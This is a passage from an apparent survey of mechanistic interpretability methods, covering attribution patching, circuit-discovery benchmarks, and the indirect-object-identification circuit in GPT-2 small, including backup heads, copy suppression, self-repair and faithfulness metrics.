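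### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge, which becomes impractical in a large model. Attribution patching, an idea of Neel Nanda's, estimates the effect of every patch from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to edges. If an edge carries activation $e$, and $L$ is the measure on the clean prompt, then

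$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} .$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keep the top ones.

The estimate treats the network as linear, so it can fail in the same way as the gradient-based attribution methods mentioned earlier. In the toy induction head, removing the match lowers its score from 5 to 0 and its attention weight by 0.73. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at a score of 5, which is 0.019, so it predicts that the weight will fall by $5 \times 0.019 \approx 0.10$.

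Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and altered values. In the toy case, the gradients at scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.249, 0.205, 0.113, 0.049 and 0.019. Their average is 0.127, which predicts a fall of 0.64. Of the two versions for real models, one blends the input embeddings of the two prompts, and the other blends activations layer by layer. *Unboxing the Black Box* credits the first to Hanna and colleagues.

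| Method | Forward passes per pair of prompts | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | One per edge | About 32,000 |
| ACDC | One per edge | About 32,000 |
| Attribution patching | Two, plus one backward pass | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Grows with the number of steps | About 5 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | Grows with steps times layers | About 60 |

The last two rows assume five steps, a common choice.

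Although attribution patching is a crude approximation, it matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried. Accurate estimates can't explain this, because on the docstring task they correlated only weakly with the real effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. The estimates can still rank edges usefully if most of the edges that matter land near the top. Syed and colleagues improved the result further by running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept.

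KL divergence doesn't work with attribution patching. For the unpatched model, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero too.

### How the methods compare

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests these methods beyond the tasks used to develop them. It adds arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question to the Mary-and-John task, and uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of different sizes and compare each circuit's logit difference with the full model's, as a ratio called faithfulness. One score is the average distance of this ratio from 1, so lower is better. They also train a model to implement a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which lets them calculate an AUC without relying on circuits found by hand.

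| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Same, with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
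| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average. Surprisingly, patching every edge exactly was often worse than estimating the effects. Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching only on fewer examples, but they also note that it tests each edge alone, and removing many edges together may have a different effect. The learned mask considers many edges at once by training a weight for each, but it wasn't the best method either.

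Mean ablation scored worse in the three right-hand columns, but those scores are computed with values from altered prompts, which favours methods that also use such values in their search. The averaging also gives equal weight to every proportion of edges from none to all, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the range, although people looking for a circuit they can understand care mostly about these small circuits.

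*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods, and another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The distance score for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small had little room to improve, and the best entries lowered it from 0.03 to 0.02. The averaged method raised a second score, which rewards circuits for doing the task strongly, from 1.85 to 2.43 in the same model. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1 on this measure, so these circuits exaggerate the behaviour, probably by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

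All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) treats pruning as a sequence of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to make them. The aim is for the agent to apply what it learned to behaviours it wasn't trained on.

### Locating heads by how much their output varies

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, describes a recipe for finding heads without altered prompts. The first step collects a head's output at one position over many prompts and measures how many directions it uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, the participation ratio is

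$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2} .$$

A head that always writes in the same direction has a ratio of 1, and one that uses two directions equally has a ratio of 2. Xu adds up how far each head's ratio exceeds 1 across training snapshots, on a logarithmic scale of tokens seen, to find heads whose output has long depended on content.

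This ranking doesn't show what the heads do, so the second step keeps only those that attend to the position the task requires, such as the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. For induction, the usual cutoff is 50 times the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly. The third step ablates all the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero, then compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

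In a small model trained to recall a code word, the first step alone identified four heads. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four others in the same layer had no effect. In larger models, the second step identified most of the heads. Pythia 410M has eleven heads above the induction cutoff, but only three of them were among the top 30 in the first ranking. Ablating all eleven reduced accuracy on synthetic induction from 3.7% to zero.

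The low starting accuracy makes such results hard to interpret, and the random controls are sometimes unstable. In Pythia 1B, which started at about 4%, ablating different random sets of eleven heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%. In OLMoE, ablating four selected heads reduced accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but ablating four random ones reduced it to 1.3%. The recipe is a quick way to find candidate heads when the researcher already knows what attention pattern to look for. It doesn't trace the connections between heads, and its causal test relies on zero ablation, which has the drawbacks described above.

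### What the methods assume

Every patching method described here needs a matched pair of prompts, aligned token positions and a short answer to score.

The altered prompt has to change the information of interest and leave the rest the same, so the researcher must already have some idea of what the model uses. The original and altered prompts together also largely define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

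Token alignment matters because patching copies an activation from one run into the same position in another. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that the positions would match. Zhang and Nanda suggest adding noise, despite its drawbacks, when tokens can't be aligned. A researcher can avoid tracking separate positions by treating each head as a single component across the whole text, as Conmy and colleagues did in the docstring task to save time. But one head in that model does two jobs at different positions, and ACDC could not separate them.

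The logit difference requires one right token and one wrong token. Mueller and colleagues left out arithmetic for Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 because these models split numbers into digits, so a two-digit answer takes more than one token. KL divergence doesn't require specifying a right and a wrong answer, but in these experiments it still compares predictions of a single next token, so it suits a name or a year much better than a long chain of reasoning.

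## The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted a task that occurs in natural English but that a short procedure can solve. They wrote 15 templates for sentences like the one about Mary and John, each with two versions, one for each order of the names in the opening clause. They drew the names at random from 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words.

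GPT-2 small does this task well. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

The following procedure is enough to find the answer:

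1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do something close to this and sorted them into seven classes. The table describes them for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Main target of attention | Effect |
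|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, (0.10) | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repetition and where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, (5.8, 5.9) | Second "John" | "went" | The same |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer later heads away from "John" |
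| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the Name Movers are missing |

The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. Both counts start at zero, so the last of the twelve layers is layer 11. The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, John. The heads in brackets have less distinct attention patterns than the rest of their class. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives the total as 28 heads, but the full paper lists these 26.

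### The heads that produce the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search backward from the logits. They replaced a head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a sentence containing three random names. The logit difference fell sharply when they did this to heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0. It rose when they did it to 10.7 or 11.10, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

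The first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more attention they gave a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues tested the OV circuits separately. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads therefore copy names in general, so they must output "Mary" in this sentence because of where they attend.

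In the example, the key at "Mary" can't contain anything about John, because his name comes later. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the Name Movers through their queries at the final "to". Using path patching, they found four, called the S-Inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

The S-Inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their effect on where the Name Movers attend depends on the position of the first "John", although they don't attend to that token directly. Some earlier head must have brought information about its position to the second "John".

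### The heads that detect the repetition

Wang and colleagues next patched paths into the values of the S-Inhibition heads and found four heads that matter at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after it, as induction heads do.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads detect repetition in general by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and among the 20 that most increased the logit of the correct next token.

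Induction heads normally depend on previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues found two of these, 2.2 and 4.11, by patching paths into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at the word after the first "John". On the random tokens, these two heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did. Wang and colleagues also looked for a variant of induction that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, in which an earlier head changes the query instead of the key. They found no significant effect, so the induction heads in this circuit seem to use the ordinary mechanism.

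Wang and colleagues found the three bracketed heads in a separate search for heads that affect the S-Inhibition heads through their keys. They suggest that these three strengthen the signal from the other heads, but the evidence for their roles is weaker. For example, head 0.10 did not stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens. On ordinary text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the name's earlier occurrence.

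### Token and position signals

The S-Inhibition heads could influence the Name Movers through two kinds of signal, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. A token signal would carry the name itself and reduce attention to "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would carry the place where "John" first occurred and reduce attention to that place.

In the original sentences the two signals always agree, so Wang and colleagues made sentences where they disagree. They ran the model on an altered sentence, saved the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads, and patched them into the run on the original sentence. The table gives the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

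| Names in the altered sentence | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John (unaltered) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Carl … Carl | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Carl, Alice … Carl | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

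In the fourth row, the token signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid, but the position signal now marks the first of the two names, which in the original sentence is "Mary". The logit difference is negative, so the position signal outweighs the token signal. Wang and colleagues found that adding the two effects describes all six results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t .$$

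Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The same method showed that the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much.

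This is the main evidence that the induction heads act as pointers here. If they were useful because of the token they copy or the name they match, changing the names should have mattered more. The token signal must therefore come mostly from elsewhere. The S-Inhibition heads could read it from the second "John", since that position already contains the name.

### What the position signal encodes

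Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of John. Lengthening the beginning of the sentence had no effect, which ruled out absolute position but not distance. They left the question open and called it one of the most interesting for future work.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a different answer using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In layer 5, they found three features whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens that had earlier come just before or after "and", so the researchers proposed that the signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

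They tested the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from sentences that had other names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. This changed the absolute positions of the names and the distance between the occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero gives 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

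This result also suggests how an induction head could supply the signal by ordinary copying. At the second "John", the head attends to the word after the first "John". That word is "went" in "When Mary and John went", but "and" in "When John and Mary went". Copying it would therefore give later heads information about which side of "and" John was on. Kissane and colleagues did not trace the mechanism this far. They also did not study how heads compute their attention, so it is still unexplained how the Name Movers use the signal to select one of the names.

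*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives related evidence from the signals that Name Mover 9.9 receives. These signals arrive at the same token but differ markedly depending on which name comes first. A signal about which side of "and" to attend to should differ in this way, because it must direct the head to the first name in one version of the prompt and to the second in the other.

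Kissane and colleagues also compared two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.5 attends to the induction target after a single matching token, while head 5.1 mostly does so only after two or more. When the researchers altered real examples so that only one token matched, 5.1's average attention to its target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. Usually only the name repeats in the Mary-and-John task, which may be why Wang and colleagues' circuit includes 5.5 but not 5.1.

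### Removing the Name Movers

Since most classes contain several heads that do much the same thing, Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some Name Movers. To check, they ablated the three they had found all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Path patching after the ablation showed that other heads were now contributing. The researchers called eight of them Backup Name Movers, a selection they acknowledge was somewhat arbitrary. They kept heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved like weak Name Movers, while the others did not particularly favour "Mary". The Negative Name Movers also became less negative, and one of them, head 10.7, began to contribute to the right answer.

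This kind of compensation is now called self-repair. It can make ablation understate a head's importance, and the three heads that normally supply the answer would seem to hardly matter if judged this way. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

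Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed it in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head changes the factor by which the network rescales the final vector, which can strengthen the contributions of the other heads even if their outputs stay the same.

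### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Movers hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when a prediction is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied what the stronger of the two, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which already occurs in the text. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

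They found evidence for it in both the OV and QK circuits of the head. Attending to a token should lower that token's own logit, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose logits the OV circuit lowered most. The QK circuit should make the head attend to the token that the model is currently predicting. To test this, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as though the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own key was the best match.

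McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They let it attend only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and let it only lower the logits of those tokens. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, with the change from ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}} = 0.769 .$$

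By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary text. Ordinary text is a much broader test than the Mary-and-John sentences, but the researchers could not say exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

Copy suppression explains the negative effect in the Mary-and-John task, because the Name Movers predict "Mary" and that name is already in the text. It also accounts for 39% of the self-repair, averaged over the task. When the researchers ablate the Name Movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. Copy suppression may also explain the heads that Olsson and colleagues found in larger models, which had high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 suppresses the token that an induction head would predict, and does so more strongly than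 any other head in GPT-2 small.

It is less clear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues propose that they reduce overconfidence or correct simple copying by earlier heads. The direct effect of head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. This supports the first idea, but it could be a side effect of copy suppression and not the reason the head forms. A third idea is that the heads offset GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which arises because the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker.

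### Backup heads or counterweights

The remaining self-repair comes from heads that copy names. By analysing the weights, McDougall and colleagues found that these heads attend less to a name when the Name Movers copy it. Without the Name Movers, these heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. This could explain why some backup heads don't favour "Mary" in the intact model.

If so, the backup heads don't need any way of detecting damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from components that already oppose the ablated one while the model is intact. Ablation can't easily show this, since it compares only two cases, with the component and without it. They therefore varied the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 gradually between their values on two sentences with the names exchanged. They wrote the contribution of a later head as

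$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for normal output, 0 for the midpoint between the two sentences, and −1 for a complete swap. The constant "own" is what the head contributes at the midpoint. If $\gamma$ is negative, the head contributes more as the Name Movers' signal weakens.

Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the last two layers, nine of them from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Seven followed this line with a clearly negative slope. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.886, so lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 raises its contribution by about 0.89. The next table lists the slopes of the Backup Name Movers alongside what Wang and colleagues saw these heads do before ablation.

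| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Slope $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | Like a Name Mover | −0.004 (not significant) |
| 10.6 | Like a Name Mover | −0.012 (not significant) |
| 10.10 | Like a Name Mover | −0.018 |
| 9.0 | Like a Name Mover | Can't respond |
| 11.9 | Copies both names equally | −0.018 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names equally | −0.084 |
| 11.2 | Prefers the first "John" | −0.127 |
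| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | Can't respond |

Removing the Name Movers doesn't change the output of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, where all heads run in parallel, and 10.0 is in a later one. Later MLP layers and the final layer normalisation may still increase the effect of that output. Calling 9.0 and 9.7 backups is misleading if it suggests that they change their output to compensate.

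Ahmad and colleagues predicted the contributions at two intermediate values of $\lambda$ from lines fitted to the other three. The predictions were accurate, which is evidence against a backup mechanism that switches on only after serious damage. Their accuracy doesn't prove the relationship is exactly linear, since another smooth curve could fit as well. The results also depend somewhat on the analysis. With a different reference for the same measurements, all ten heads had significant slopes.

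### Repeating the indirect object

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after John and Mary are introduced and before John gives something away. As a control, they used the same passages but put the subject's name, John, in the added sentence.

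| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence does no harm by itself, so the errors come from repeating "Mary". This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

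The model still preferred the right name in 76.6% of these passages. The three-step procedure doesn't explain this, because it would discard both names and have nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition heads attended to both the second "John" and the second "Mary", but they did not work out how the model usually chose correctly.

### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit consists only of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place in nearly all their experiments. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first had little effect, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating the first MLP layer alone had a similar effect. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues did not determine what those layers contribute or study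 the role of layer normalisation.

They also had less evidence about the early heads than about the Name Movers. They did not examine the weights to check whether the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy positions, or whether the induction heads have the properties that Elhage and colleagues found in small models.

The class names describe only what the heads do in these sentences. Kissane and colleagues inspected the features associated with all 144 heads and estimated that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. For example, Backup Name Mover 10.2 also copies digits from earlier in a text and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. Ablating it damaged both abilities more than ablating any other head in its layer did.

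The part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues understood least was why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to investigate such questions without altered prompts. Leaving aside constants, they split a head's attention score into 64 terms, using the singular value decomposition of its QK matrix:

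$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_j) .$$

Each term measures how strongly the current position contains one direction, $u_k$, and the attended position contains another, $v_k$. Many terms roughly cancel, so Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms that together add nothing to the score. This usually left 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three. They then measured how much each earlier head had written in the remaining directions.

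This method needs only one forward pass and removes nothing from the model, so self-repair can't distort the results. It recovered known parts of the circuit and revealed redundant paths between heads that earlier work had missed. But Franco and Crovella traced only connections between attention heads, so it is still unknown whether MLP layers help direct the S-Inhibition heads.

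## Tests of whether a circuit explains the behaviour

Wang and colleagues' experiments show what individual heads do in the Mary-and-John sentences, but not whether the 26 heads together account for the behaviour. They proposed three tests for this, and their own circuit did not fully pass them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit $C$ on its own, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLP layers in place. $F(C)$ is the resulting average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the full model. In the tests below, $\setminus$ means "without".

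| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other heads in it for which $\lvert F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is large |

The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they recovered 87% of its logit difference.

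Wang and colleagues use an example to show why faithfulness isn't enough. A model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gets the answer right if either one works. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in that case and 0 otherwise. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ measures a logit difference of 3, the same as the full model's, and misses half the mechanism. The completeness test reveals the omission when $K$, the set of components removed from both the proposed circuit and the model, is $C_1$. The proposed circuit's logit difference falls to 0, while the model's stays at 3 because $C_2$ still works.

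The example also shows why the minimality test uses an extra set $K$. If the proposed circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one head from $C_1$ doesn't change the score because $C_2$ still works, so the head looks useless. If we first remove $C_2$ as the set $K$, removing the same head lowers the score from 3 to 0.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test completeness on every one. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets from a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatch was small for the random subsets and the classes, but the greedy search found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not explain why they behave differently in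 the circuit and in the model.

In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$. This is a low threshold, since 1% of the original value is less than 0.04 logits.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads, which leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and the three heads with less distinct attention patterns. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. One likely reason is that the Negative Name Movers lower the logit difference, so leaving them out offsets other losses. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit is incomplete. For example, when the Name Movers are removed, the model still has backup heads, but the simpler circuit does not. The two circuits did about equally badly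 when a greedy search chose which heads to remove.

### Self-repair and importance scores

The backup heads are one case of self-repair, which affects any method that judges a component by ablating it. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing two changes in the logit of the correct next token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3.

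McGrath and colleagues measured how much later layers compensate for ablation in a model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They scored each layer by its direct contribution to the top token's logit and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and the two scores correlated poorly except in the late layers. When they ablated attention layers around the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

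Part of the repair came from later attention layers, usually just one, that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top token but now lowered it less. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does much the same when the Name Movers are missing.

Rushing and Nanda traced some of this second effect to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

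Rescaling by the final layer normalisation accounts for some of the repair. If it divides the residual stream by $S$ before ablation and by $S'$ afterwards,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor by 2%, the first term is about $+0.3$ and the second about $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, although no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this figure as only a rough guide. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the divisor every time, compared with 91% of the time when they replaced the head's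 output with its output on other text.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even in undamaged models, what a layer writes to the residual stream tends to point partly against what the previous layer wrote. This held in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated. Unrelated random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Each layer also adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer should therefore weaken the correction that follows, which would look like self-repair. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so these corrections can't explain the backup behaviour in the Mary-and-John circuit.

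McGrath and colleagues see self-repair as a problem for automatic methods that remove components in order of their ablation effect. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about its effect on finding circuits, since a researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and most still have a visible effect after partial repair, so the errors should mostly concern borderline heads. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression, without testing it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads don't undergo self-repair. If that is right, ablations of induction heads are more trustworthy than ablations of Name Movers.

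### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with different choices and measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
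| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single altered prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the most direct test of their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

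The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme scores are not very informative, because the percentage becomes very large when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero. The spread in the middle half is a more serious problem. It means the circuit matches the model on average partly because errors in opposite directions cancel.

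The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, even in a model whose program is known. One of the tiny compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head receives position information through one connection from the input. Replacing the value on that connection with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had compared circuits found with altered prompts against a reference circuit that was correct for zero ablation, which explains the poor scores in that setting. When Miller and colleagues used the matching reference, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

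Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit must supply it too. They do not conclude that the Mary-and-John circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices. The field still had no standard procedure in late 2026, when Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework for evaluating such claims.

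### Formal hypothesis tests

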